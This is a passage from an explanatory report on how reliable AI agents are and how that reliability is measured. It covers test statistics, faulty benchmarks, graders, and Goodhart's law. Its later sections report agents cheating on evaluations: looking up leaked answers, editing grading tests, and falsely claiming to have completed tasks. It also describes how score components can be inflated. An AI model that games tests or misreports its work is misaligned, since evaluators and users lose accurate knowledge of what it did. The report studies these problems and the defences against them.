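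The remaining 10% of doubt matters a great deal. Strigini (2025) supposes that the failure rate would be one in 100 if the original argument were wrong. The overall chance of failure is then

90% × 0.0000001 + 10% × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

which is 10,000 times worse than the claim. Clean operation reduces this figure, because a system that failed once in 100 uses would soon reveal itself. After 1,000 clean runs, the most damaging possibility left is a failure rate of about one in 1,000, low enough to have escaped notice. Taking that as the worst case, the chance that the next run fails is about 0.004%, compared with 0.1% for an observer who started with no knowledge. The prior evidence has improved the result about 25 times, but it is still about 400 times worse than the original claim.

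The starting confidence has to be justified, which is difficult. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where a thorough safety assessment was badly wrong. A good track record with earlier products adds little. If a company's last five agents were all dependable and it had no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the sixth a 6/7 chance of being dependable. Salako and Zhao add that an assessor who starts with too little confidence may gain nothing from testing, because if runs may be correlated, a growing record without failures can eventually lower confidence.

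Prior evidence is strongest for simple parts that don't depend on machine learning. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the example of a separate subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Similarly, the retailer could have its payment software refuse any refund above $100, whatever the agent requests. This check would take only a few lines of ordinary code, and it would support a claim about large losses that even millions of agent runs without a failure could not support.

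Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use early operation as evidence. A company starts on a small scale, where the total risk is acceptable even under pessimistic assumptions, and safe operation at each scale then supports the next increase. This suits an expansion to more users of the same kind better than one that adds new tasks or permissions at each stage.

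### Faster tests and earlier stopping

Accelerated testing runs the system faster than it would operate in real life. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing to reach the expected first failure, while one that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years. They consider this optimistic, since slow systems usually do more work per input, and someone has to check whether each answer is right. Agents can run in parallel on simulated customers, so running time is a smaller obstacle for them. Someone still has to grade their work, though, and the simulated customers may not behave like real ones.

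Testers can also concentrate on the cases where failures are likely. Suppose leaks can happen only when two customers share a name, which is true of one request in 1,000. About 3,000 clean runs on such requests would show a leak rate of at most 0.1% among them, and therefore at most one in a million across all requests. A random sample would need 3 million clean runs to show the same. Importance sampling is a more general version of this idea, in which testers make rare situations more common and then correct the estimate to account for it. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need validated simulation models, detailed data or fully specified prior beliefs. If leaks also happened in some situation that the retailer hadn't thought of, its 3,000 runs would miss them.

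Sequential tests let an evaluator check results after every run and stop once the evidence is sufficient. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses one based on likelihood ratios. The evaluator chooses an acceptable failure rate p₀ and an unacceptable rate q. Each clean run adds ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − q)) to a running total, and each failure subtracts ln(q / p₀). The agent passes when the total reaches ln(1 / β), where β is the tolerated chance of passing a bad agent.

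With p₀ at 0.1%, q at 1% and β at 5%, a clean run adds about 0.009 to the total and a failure subtracts about 2.3. An agent without failures passes after 332 runs, and it needs about 255 more for each failure. An agent whose chance of failure is always at least 1% has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however long the test continues. This holds even if the runs aren't independent. By contrast, if the evaluator waited for 299 clean runs in a row and restarted the count after each failure, an agent that fails 1% of the time would eventually pass, after about 1,900 runs on average.

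This flexibility doesn't make very low failure rates easier to demonstrate, since the sequential test needs slightly more failure-free runs than the 299 of a fixed test. The number of runs needed also grows quickly as the acceptable and unacceptable rates get closer, roughly quadrupling each time the gap halves. In one of Singh's examples, distinguishing a rate of 45% from one of 46% takes about 22,900 runs. The guarantee covers only the period of the test, so it doesn't apply if the agent behaves differently after passing.

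## Does the test measure what it is supposed to measure?

More runs reduce the random error in a score, but they don't correct a faulty test. If the answer key for a refund task is wrong, an agent that handles the refund correctly will fail the task in every run. Even if nobody is trying to cheat, errors like this can arise when people write the tasks, when a language model plays the customer, when a grader judges the result, and when a formula turns the verdicts into a number.

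### Faulty tasks

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues identified faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the remaining 26. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose significantly for every agent. Predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most. Consistency and robustness showed no reliable improvement.

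The formulas help explain this pattern. An agent might state 80% confidence on every task and solve 80% of the sound tasks, but get credit for only 40% of the faulty ones. Across all 50 tasks, its accuracy would be 61% and its calibration 0.81. On the 26 sound tasks, its accuracy would be 80% and its calibration 1.00. The agent would look overconfident only because of the faulty answer keys. A wrong key can also make an agent look consistent, because a task that it fails in all five runs has an outcome consistency of 1. Removing that task may lower the agent's average consistency.

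Another weakness of the airline tasks is that an agent can pass many of them without doing anything. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites research by Zhu and colleagues in which a do-nothing agent passed 38% of them. If the airline's policy forbids the change a customer wants, the correct result in τ-bench's database check is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Refusing is correct in these cases, but the check can't distinguish an agent that applied the policy from one that never read it.

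If an agent that does nothing scores 38% on a set of tasks, an agent that scores 60% is only about 35% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. Claude 3 Haiku scored 20.5% on the sound tasks, lower than the do-nothing agent's score on the full set.

The do-nothing agent could also get an excellent reliability score, since it would behave the same way every time. If it always stated its average success rate as its confidence, its R would be about 0.92 or higher, compared with 0.89 for GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks. Evaluators can guard against this by running a do-nothing agent through every test and publishing its results. The retailer should also report its agent's results on valid refund requests separately from those on requests the agent should refuse.

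Faults in the testing software can make agents look worse than they are. The Princeton University team found that a missing software import had caused its agent to fail every GAIA task that involved an Excel file. The agent also had a function for reading restricted files but none for writing them. The team fixed both problems and closed several routes by which agents could find the answers.

### Simulated customers

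Evaluators use simulated customers because recruiting real ones for every test would be slow and expensive. Caban summarises a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than real people. Tests with simulated customers understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

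The error also varied with the real customers' dialect. Results with simulated and real customers differed by an average of about 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and about 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Agents also succeeded less often with the second group, and results for speakers of Indian English showed a similar pattern. A retailer that tested only with Standard American English could approve an agent that serves many of its customers noticeably worse.

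Scores also depend on the simulated customer's temperament. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an Amazon study of automated agent testing, replaced the default simulated customer with six types who differed in patience, cooperativeness and assertiveness. Across 12 versions of an agent, some deliberately impaired, average success on retail tasks fell from 47% to 27%. A test with one cooperative customer would have missed many of these failures.

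Simulated customers are more dependable for ranking agents than for estimating how often one agent will fail. When Bodhwani and colleagues had a different model play the customers, the automated ranking of 25 agents still closely matched the agents' actual success rates. But the retailer has one agent and needs to know how often it will be wrong, so errors in the simulation matter more to it than to a company choosing among many agents. Caban suggests running at least 50 tasks with both real and simulated users and comparing the results separately for at least two groups of users.

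### Graders

A program that checks a database applies the same rule every time, but the rule may be wrong. Caban gives the example of a question asking for the capital of France, where the grader accepts any answer containing the word "Paris", including "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". More elaborate checks have similar problems. Caban reports a finding by Zhu and colleagues that adding test cases to a widely used coding benchmark changed 41% of its leaderboard.

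Language models can grade answers that no simple rule covers, but they sometimes give credit for work that an agent never did. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on up to 233 tasks each. A language model graded 4,096 of the 9,218 runs, either alone or together with a program. The researchers then used simple rules to flag 182 positive scores that had little evidence behind them, such as scores for runs in which the agent had not produced a required file. A second model from a different company reviewed the flagged runs and judged 143 of the scores unsupported, though some of these may have been partial credit.

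In 86 of those runs, the agent repeated itself until it ran out of space and left the task unfinished. In 26, the grader mistook the reference answer in its own instructions for the agent's answer. For example, one agent reported no unusual values in a table and received credit for finding the two that the instructions listed. In another 20, the agent wrote text that resembled a tool call but never ran the tool. A refund agent that told a customer "I have issued your refund" without making the payment might fool a grader in the same way.

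The 143 unsupported scores make up only 3.5% of the scores that a model assigned, but 124 of them went to the 12 models that the researchers ran on their own computer. Given the number of tasks each model attempted, about 10% of those models' graded runs had unsupported scores, compared with 0.7% for the 30 commercial models. The errors therefore made the 12 models, which were the weaker group, look better and narrowed the measured gap between the two groups.

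The audit may have missed some errors, because the second model reviewed only the flagged scores and the audit did not cover good work that the grader had wrongly failed. Human experts scored a sample of 100 runs. The grader's original scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the corrected scores differed by 0.049.

### When a model's ranking is trustworthy

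Many companies choose between versions of an agent by having a language model score each version's conversations with simulated customers. Bodhwani and colleagues tested how often this procedure picks the better agent. They collected about 3,700 conversations from 25 agents, built from 14 models by six companies, on retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They compared the grader's scores with the benchmark's checks, which mostly test whether the agent made the right changes to the database.

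The grader could see the company's policy and every tool call. Its ranking of the agents closely matched the ranking from the checks, with a correlation of 0.94. When two agents' success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, the grader preferred the worse one in less than 1% of pairs. When the difference was smaller, it preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs. The uncertainty range for that figure is about 12% to 50%, so the grader may do no better than chance on these closer pairs.

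Errors in the checks may account for part of the 31%, since Bodhwani and colleagues treated the checks as correct. The checks can also rank two similar agents in the wrong order when the number of tasks is limited. Even so, the result matters for the retailer, because a new version of its agent will often be only slightly better or worse than the current one.

The grader was less useful for judging whether an individual conversation had succeeded. The agent had failed the task in 20% of the conversations the grader accepted, compared with 40% of all conversations. This is better than having no grader, but the error rate is still far too high for a company that wants to issue refunds without approval.

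Grader errors are especially misleading when the event is rare, as rule violations usually are. The Princeton safety metrics rely on GPT-4o to find violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this has reliability problems. A grader might catch 80% of violations but also wrongly report a violation in 3% of clean runs. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, this grader will report violations in about 3.8% of them, and nearly four-fifths of those reports will be false alarms. If the agent becomes ten times safer, the reported rate will fall only to about 3.1%.

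### Why graders can agree closely and still be wrong

Evaluators often check graders by measuring how much they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two graders who pass almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two graders, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's κ is 1 when two graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. If each grader passes 95% of runs, chance predicts that they will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about −0.05, and they never fail the same run.

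Caban reports a comparison by Gurram that used κ to measure how closely automated graders agreed with human graders. Agreement was 0.049 for a simple text-matching grader, 0.567 for a single small language model and 0.432 for a group of three models. Two people agreed with each other at κ = 0.835. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluation and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so that share may not hold for the whole field.

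Even when κ is high, graders may be wrong, because they may share a misunderstanding or lack the same piece of evidence. In the Amazon study, three people rated 150 conversations without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. They agreed closely about how satisfying each conversation was, and language models gave similar ratings. But the agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that the people found satisfying, compared with 57.3% of all 150. The people rated only 40 conversations as satisfying, so the first figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and satisfaction and success could still be weakly linked. The raters' agreement shows that they shared a view of good service, but it isn't evidence that customers got what they needed.

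Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote errs 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote still errs 10% of the time, even though the graders agree on everything. When Bodhwani and colleagues averaged the scores of four language models, the average chose the worse agent in 27 of 87 close pairs, as many as the best single model. Letting the grader decline to choose when its scores for two agents were too close helped more, cutting the error rate to 14.8% among the pairs it did rank.

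Low agreement is easier to interpret, because if experts don't share a standard, there is none to check an automated grader against. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' answers about mental health and agreed less than chance would predict. So high agreement is necessary when the judgment is subjective, but the retailer also needs to compare its grader's verdicts with independent evidence, such as payment records.

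### An error in the consistency formula

Even with sound tasks and correct grading, a mistake in the formula can distort the score. The first version of the Princeton paper calculated outcome consistency for each task as

1 − s² / (p(1 − p)), with negative results set to 0

where p is the share of runs that succeed and s² is the sample variance, a measure of how much the outcomes vary. To calculate s², the formula divides by K − 1 instead of K, where K is the number of runs. For outcomes that can only be 1 or 0, this gives

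s² = p(1 − p) × K / (K − 1)

The two p(1 − p) terms cancel, which leaves 1 − K / (K − 1). For five runs, that is 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, whatever p is. Every task with mixed outcomes therefore scored 0. Tasks with five successes or five failures have no variance, so they scored 1.

The effect is visible in the earlier example of an agent that attempts four tasks five times each:

| Successes in five runs | First formula | Corrected formula |
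|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Average** | **0.50** | **0.60** |

The Princeton University team attributes the error to dividing by K − 1. But dividing by K would not have fixed it alone, because the variance would then equal p(1 − p), and every mixed task would still score 1 − 1 = 0. The correction works because it also changes the comparison. It divides the variance by 1/4, the largest value it can have at any success rate:

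1 − p(1 − p) / (1/4) = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

Under the first formula, an agent that improved from three successes to four on a task got no credit for becoming more consistent. The effect on the overall score, R, was smaller because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it. The correction raises R by about 0.01 in the four-task example, and would raise it by 0.04 for an agent that succeeded in four of five runs on every task.

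Four readers were able to report the mistake independently to the Princeton team because the team had published its formula. A company that buys a score with an unpublished formula has no comparable protection.

### Do the losses multiply?

A test may have several of these problems at once. Caban proposes a model for combining them:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ measures how well the tasks represent the job, V₂ how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. Each runs from 0 to 1. A test that loses 30% of its validity at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third would keep at most

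0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

Caban calls this model a heuristic, not a proved theorem, and says it assumes the losses are independent. The result can change a lot if they are not. Suppose that 30 of 100 tasks are faulty, the simulated customer misbehaves in 20 and the grader errs in 25. About 42 tasks will have none of these problems if the problems are independent, 70 if they overlap as much as possible, and 25 if they never overlap.

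Problems could easily overlap, since an ambiguous task may confuse both the simulated customer and the grader. In this example, 0.42 would then be too low as an upper limit. Caban worries about the opposite error, that if one company's models write the tasks, play the users and grade the results, their shared biases may make the test less valid than separate measurements of each stage suggest. The Amazon study gives some support for this concern. Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher grades than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale.

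The three values are also different kinds of quantity, which makes their product hard to interpret. If half of the runs pass, a κ of 0.75 corresponds to agreement on 87.5% of them, so it doesn't mean that the grader is wrong 25% of the time. Errors can cancel out, too. If an unusually difficult simulated customer lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 70%, and the grader then wrongly passes a third of the failures, the reported rate will be 80% again.

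Caban doesn't calculate a total for any real benchmark. Some benchmarks use a single fixed rule as their grader, so agreement between graders has no meaning for them, and nobody has published the necessary measurements for the rest. Caban's value of 0.62 for V₁ on τ-bench's retail tasks comes from the do-nothing agent's results on the airline tasks, not from a measurement of the retail tasks.

The paper nevertheless recommends that companies not base important decisions on a test whose total is 0.50 or less unless they have independent evidence. In the 100-task example, the same three error rates are compatible with any total from 0.25 to 0.70, so the retailer could not tell whether its test's total is above 0.50.

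The retailer could instead measure the combined error directly. While employees still approve every refund, it could have an auditor check a random sample of the agent's original proposals and compare the result with the test score. If the agent gets 98% of refunds right in the test but 91% in the audit, the seven-point gap includes errors from every stage, whether or not they are independent. The retailer could then examine the tasks, simulated customers and grader separately to find the cause.

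## How are reliability scores gamed?

When a score decides whether an agent gets more permissions, people have a reason to raise it, and the easiest way to raise it may not make the agent more dependable. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

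El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the real goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can make the real result worse. A loophole that gives an agent full marks for no work creates a very large gap.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains each one. A retailer that chose its refund agent by a reliability score could encounter all four.

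Regressional Goodhart happens because a measure matches the goal imperfectly. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones. If the retailer picks the highest-scoring of several agents, it selects partly for ability and partly for luck, so that agent will usually do worse once deployed than its score suggests.

In extremal Goodhart, a measure correlates with the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among typical agents, the more consistent one may well be the better choice. But the easiest way for an agent to be perfectly consistent is to do the same thing every time, such as refuse every refund request.

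Causal Goodhart occurs when people optimize a measure that is correlated with their goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may be correlated with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, careful refund agents might ask customers for confirmation more often. Training an agent to ask more often would improve its record of following the rules, but would not reduce wrong refunds if it ignored the replies.

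Adversarial Goodhart is active manipulation of the measure. A vendor might tune its agent to the published test tasks, or the agent might look up the answers. The 2022 paper describes manipulation by the agent as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak, but warns that later models might be capable of it.

### Trying versions until one passes

Selection can mislead the retailer even if everyone is honest. Suppose an agent must get at least 95 of 100 test refunds right. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will sometimes manage this by luck. The chance is the sum of the probabilities of zero to five failures:

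P(pass) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(100 − i), for i = 0 to 5, which is about 0.058

Now suppose the engineers test ten versions with slightly different instructions, and none of the changes affects the true success rate. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − (1 − 0.058)^10 ≈ 0.45

The best of the ten versions will score about 94% on average, four points above its true rate. With 40 versions, the chance that at least one passes rises to 91%. The chance is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same tasks, as variants of one agent often will. Running a single version ten times and submitting the best result has the same effect as choosing the best of ten versions.

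The remedy is to use fresh tasks for the final test. The engineers can try as many versions as they like on the first 100 tasks, but the version they choose then has to pass on 100 new ones. An agent with a true success rate of 90% again has only a 5.8% chance of passing, so the whole procedure approves such an agent about 2.6% of the time. An agent with a true success rate of 96% would pass the final test 79% of the time.

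Raising the threshold is a weaker remedy. If the retailer required 97 successes, at least one of ten 90% versions would still pass 7.6% of the time, while a single 96% agent would pass only 43% of the time. The retailer would also need to know how many versions the engineers had tried, as it would with the sequential test described earlier. That test limits the chance of passing one bad agent to 5%, but with ten bad agents, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 40%.

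Fresh tasks are a fair test only once. If the engineers see the results, adjust the agent and run it on the same tasks again, those tasks have helped select the version being scored.

### Inflating the components

A developer can raise a component of the Princeton score in several ways without making the agent more useful. The simplest is to lower accuracy under normal conditions, because robustness is measured relative to it. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when requests are reworded has a robustness of 72/80, or 0.90. If an update lowers the two accuracies to 60% and 58%, robustness rises to 0.97, even though the agent now fails on 42% of reworded requests instead of 28%.

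Caching, or storing an answer and reusing it, raises consistency. If the agent saves its first result for each test task and repeats it in the other four runs, every task gets an outcome consistency of 1, whether the saved result is right or wrong. This could lower the resource consistency score. If one run uses the full amount of resources and four use none, the coefficient of variation is 2 and the score is exp(−2), or 0.14. But a developer could avoid this by filling the cache before the test, so that all five runs use equally few resources. Real customers would gain little from caching, because their requests are rarely identical.

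A developer can also improve an agent's calibration score without improving its judgment. Subtracting 25 percentage points from every stated confidence would turn the earlier agent that always states 95% into the one that always states 70%, and raise its calibration from 0.75 to 1.00.

The harm severity metric can improve when an agent behaves worse. It averages severity only over tasks with violations, so an agent can raise it by adding minor violations to a serious one. One high-severity violation in 100 tasks gives a harm severity metric of 0, and nine additional low-severity violations raise it to 0.675. The combined safety score correctly falls from 0.99 to about 0.97, so the problem arises when harm severity is published alone.

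Declining hard tasks raises several components of a reliability score at once. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks, and succeeds on the other half 50% of the time, or 30% of the time when they are reworded. It states its true chance of success on each task. The table shows how its scores change if it starts declining the hard half and stating 0% confidence on those tasks. The other two consistency components stay at 0.80, and the other two robustness metrics stay at 1.

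| | Attempts every task | Declines the hard half |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Brier metric | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| R | 0.84 | 0.96 |

A retailer might prefer an agent that completes fewer requests if it passes the hard ones to an employee. The agent's reliability score is misleading only when nobody reports how many requests it declined. Without that number, an agent that could complete three-quarters of the work would appear less reliable than one that completes half and declines the hard requests.

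Published results already show the effect of low accuracy on robustness, with no manipulation needed. Claude 3 Haiku is one example. Another is the agent with the highest robustness on the Princeton University leaderboard, which scores 0.99 but solves only about half of its tasks. The other effects are inferred from the formulas. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for reliability scores without addressing the underlying failures, but they give no example of this happening.

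### How agents could reach the answers in GAIA

The evidence that agents find shortcuts on their own is much stronger. The Princeton University team audited the software that ran its agent on GAIA, a set of questions with short factual answers, and found three shortcuts to the answers.

In the first case, each task's input file held the question and, to make grading easier, the correct answer. The software gave the agent only the part it needed, but the agent could open the folder that contained the whole file. The team removed the answers from the files.

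The second was a clue. Many questions come with attachments, and the software gave the agent their full file paths, which included the name "gaia-benchmark". The path contained no answers, but it told the agent that it was taking a well-known test and what to search for. The team removed the name. (Whether models behave differently when they recognise a safety test is a separate problem.)

The third was the web, where copies of GAIA's answers are available. The team found many cases in which the agent went straight to one. Many GAIA questions require browsing, so the team could not disconnect the agent and instead blocked the common sites that host the benchmark. Other sites may still have copies.

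The audit showed that agents used the third route. The team reports only that agents could have obtained the information through the other two. It does not report how much the leaks had raised GAIA scores, and it released the fixes together with new models and a corrected consistency formula, so comparing the old and new results would not isolate the effect of the leaks. The team's broad conclusion, that accuracy has improved faster than reliability, held after the changes.

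The closest estimate of how much leaked answers raise scores comes from the testing company Scale AI. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, models' performance on the benchmarks Scale AI was running fell by about 15% when the company blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Those were different models and tests, so the figure indicates only that such leaks can matter.

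Looking up answers online could raise or lower R. An agent that looks up the answer in every run will be consistent, cope with rewording and be right to state high confidence. One that finds the answer in only some runs will look less consistent than if the answers had never been online.

An agent can end up cheating on a benchmark without setting out to. Kirgis (2025), a member of the Princeton team, describes an example in conference slides on an analysis of 2,184 trajectories. In that run, Claude Sonnet 3.7's web search turned up the benchmark's dataset, and the agent then went to the benchmark's page and found the answer.

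### How often agents cheat

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published CAISI's search of its own past test logs. They define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. The definition doesn't depend on what the model intended, because a solution the evaluator didn't intend spoils the measurement either way.

Language models searched the logs, and people confirmed each successful case. The table gives lower bounds on the share of logs in which cheating produced a successful solution.

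| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found published solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

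These low rates are averages over models that behaved very differently. The 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified comes from five tasks, and CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini was responsible for all of them. It attempted 498 tasks, so its own rate was 1%. Cheating at that rate would not change a ranking of agents that solve half of the tasks, but it would be a serious problem for a company trying to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, because the cheating rate would be as large as the failure rate in question.

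Models tried to game their scores much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models that CAISI checked tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. Five models edited the tests used to grade their code, which also failed because the grader restores the original tests before running them.

CAISI describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding loopholes.

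### How many recorded passes hold up

A more recent audit covers current models. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, took runs that a benchmark had already marked as passes and made four checks:

- Does the benchmark's own grader still give a full pass when it grades the saved output again?
- Can the answer be traced to a calculation the agent ran or a source it read?
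- Is the agent's claim to have completed the task true?
- Do five runs of the task all end in the same result band (pass, partial or fail)?

On 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, five models had 84 recorded passes, of which 19 (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work in the command line, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) cleared all four.

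Many of the remaining passes failed because the result changed between runs. Others failed because the grader gave a different verdict the second time, or because the auditors could not run the grader again. These failures do not show that the agents cheated. Instability was the main problem on Terminal-Bench, where 68 of the 180 passes came from tasks with unstable results. The re-grading and stability checks alone left 90 of the 180 passes, and the checks for untraceable answers and false claims removed only another 14.

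Untraceable answers were more common on Agents' Last Exam. Among the 97 tasks that the auditors could regrade, Sediqin and colleagues classified 10% of Claude Opus 5's runs as "gamed", compared with 51% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Among runs recorded as passes, 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22 and 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 were "gamed". The label means that the answer was correct but the record does not show how the agent got it. The agent may have guessed it, remembered it from training or worked it out without running any code. People checked the trajectories for all 49 of GPT-5.6 Sol's "gamed" verdicts by hand and confirmed each one.

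Agents also said they had completed tasks when they had not. Re-grading confirmed this in 17 of Claude Opus 5's 97 runs and 55 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A retailer that counted refunds by the agent's closing messages would therefore overstate the agent's success rate.

The audit's results also show how choosing the best runs can raise a score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. A company that counted only the best run of each task would report twice as many successes as one that required all five runs to pass.

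The stability check gives inconsistent results when repeated. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet on the 87 tasks, 25% of them changed result band between runs. In a second set of runs on 50 of the same tasks, 46% did.

### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars provide the closest precedent for a public reliability number. For years, California required companies with testing permits to report how many miles their cars drove and how often they "disengaged". A disengagement meant that the car left autonomous mode because its technology had failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

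Dividing miles driven by the number of disengagements gives a simple score, and companies used it to show progress. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved in 2018, to one per 11,017 miles. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019 and its rival Cruise averaged 12,221, though by then the companies themselves were questioning the value of the data.

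The number of disengagements a company reported depended heavily on what it chose to count. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* found that Cruise had listed only disengagements during what it called "planned tests". Nissan left out disengagements at the start and end of a drive, while Nvidia included them. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in the state because it gathered its data from customers' cars during normal driving.

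Changing which failures count can greatly change a reliability score. Apple recorded 76,557 manual takeovers and software disengagements in the 24,604 miles its self-driving cars drove between April 2017 and June 2018, or about three per mile. In July 2018 it began to report only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. It counted 28 of these in the next 56,135 miles, or one per 2,005 miles, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). The new count was arguably more relevant to safety, but nobody could compare it with the old one or with other companies' figures.

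Companies could also change their disengagement rate without changing the definition of a disengagement. Driving on easier roads would lower the rate. Telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over would also lower it, but would make the tests more dangerous. Starting to test in heavy rain would be useful but would make a company look worse. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* adds that companies used their permits for different kinds of testing, which made their rates hard to compare.

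The largest omission was in the rules, which required companies to report disengagements only for cars with testing permits. The duty therefore ended when a company received a deployment permit and its cars began to serve the public.

California replaced its disengagement reports in April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report system failures that make a test driver take over, and immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. Companies with deployment permits must report these too.

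Companies must also report hard braking by cars with testing permits. The California State Assembly paper defines this as a loss of at least 3 metres per second in speed, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. This leaves a company much less room for interpretation than "when safety requires it". System failures are harder to define precisely, because someone still has to decide whether a malfunction caused the driver to take over. The rules are new, so it is too early to know whether the figures will be harder to game.

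The refund retailer's equivalent of a disengagement rate is the share of proposed refunds that employees reject. If the customer service team has to bring that share below 1% before it can drop the approval step, employees may approve doubtful refunds or record some rejections as "minor corrections". A fixed definition of a rejection, such as any change to the amount or the recipient, would prevent the mislabeling but not the approval of doubtful refunds.

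### Which defences have been tested

Technical barriers against specific shortcuts have the best evidence of working. In CAISI's logs, restoring the original tests before grading defeated every attempt to edit them, and Scale AI's block on Hugging Face had a measurable effect. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline and allows only approved websites in cybersecurity tests.

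However, closing one loophole can expose others. The AI company Poolside found that its coding agent was copying solutions from old records left in the test files. After Poolside removed the records, it reviewed further runs and found several deeper layers of cheating. Its paper *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* concludes that patching benchmarks alone could not fix the deepest layer.

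Reading trajectories can reveal shortcuts that nobody has blocked. CAISI's automated reviewers became more reliable once they had each task's intended solution, but human checks of the cases they flag can't show how many they missed. Sediqin and colleagues measured how many their own check missed by inserting correct answers into runs it had cleared. The check caught 36 of 38 answers that had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 that the agent's own code had written into the output, so such a check misses most shortcuts disguised in this way.

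Other defences are plausible but have less evidence. CAISI stated the rules more clearly in its instructions, which reduced false alarms from its reviewers, but it doesn't report whether agents cheated less. It also suggests adding checks that the agent doesn't know about. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new variations of each task, partly to stop agents from looking up answers, but they used fixed sets of tasks for their own score.

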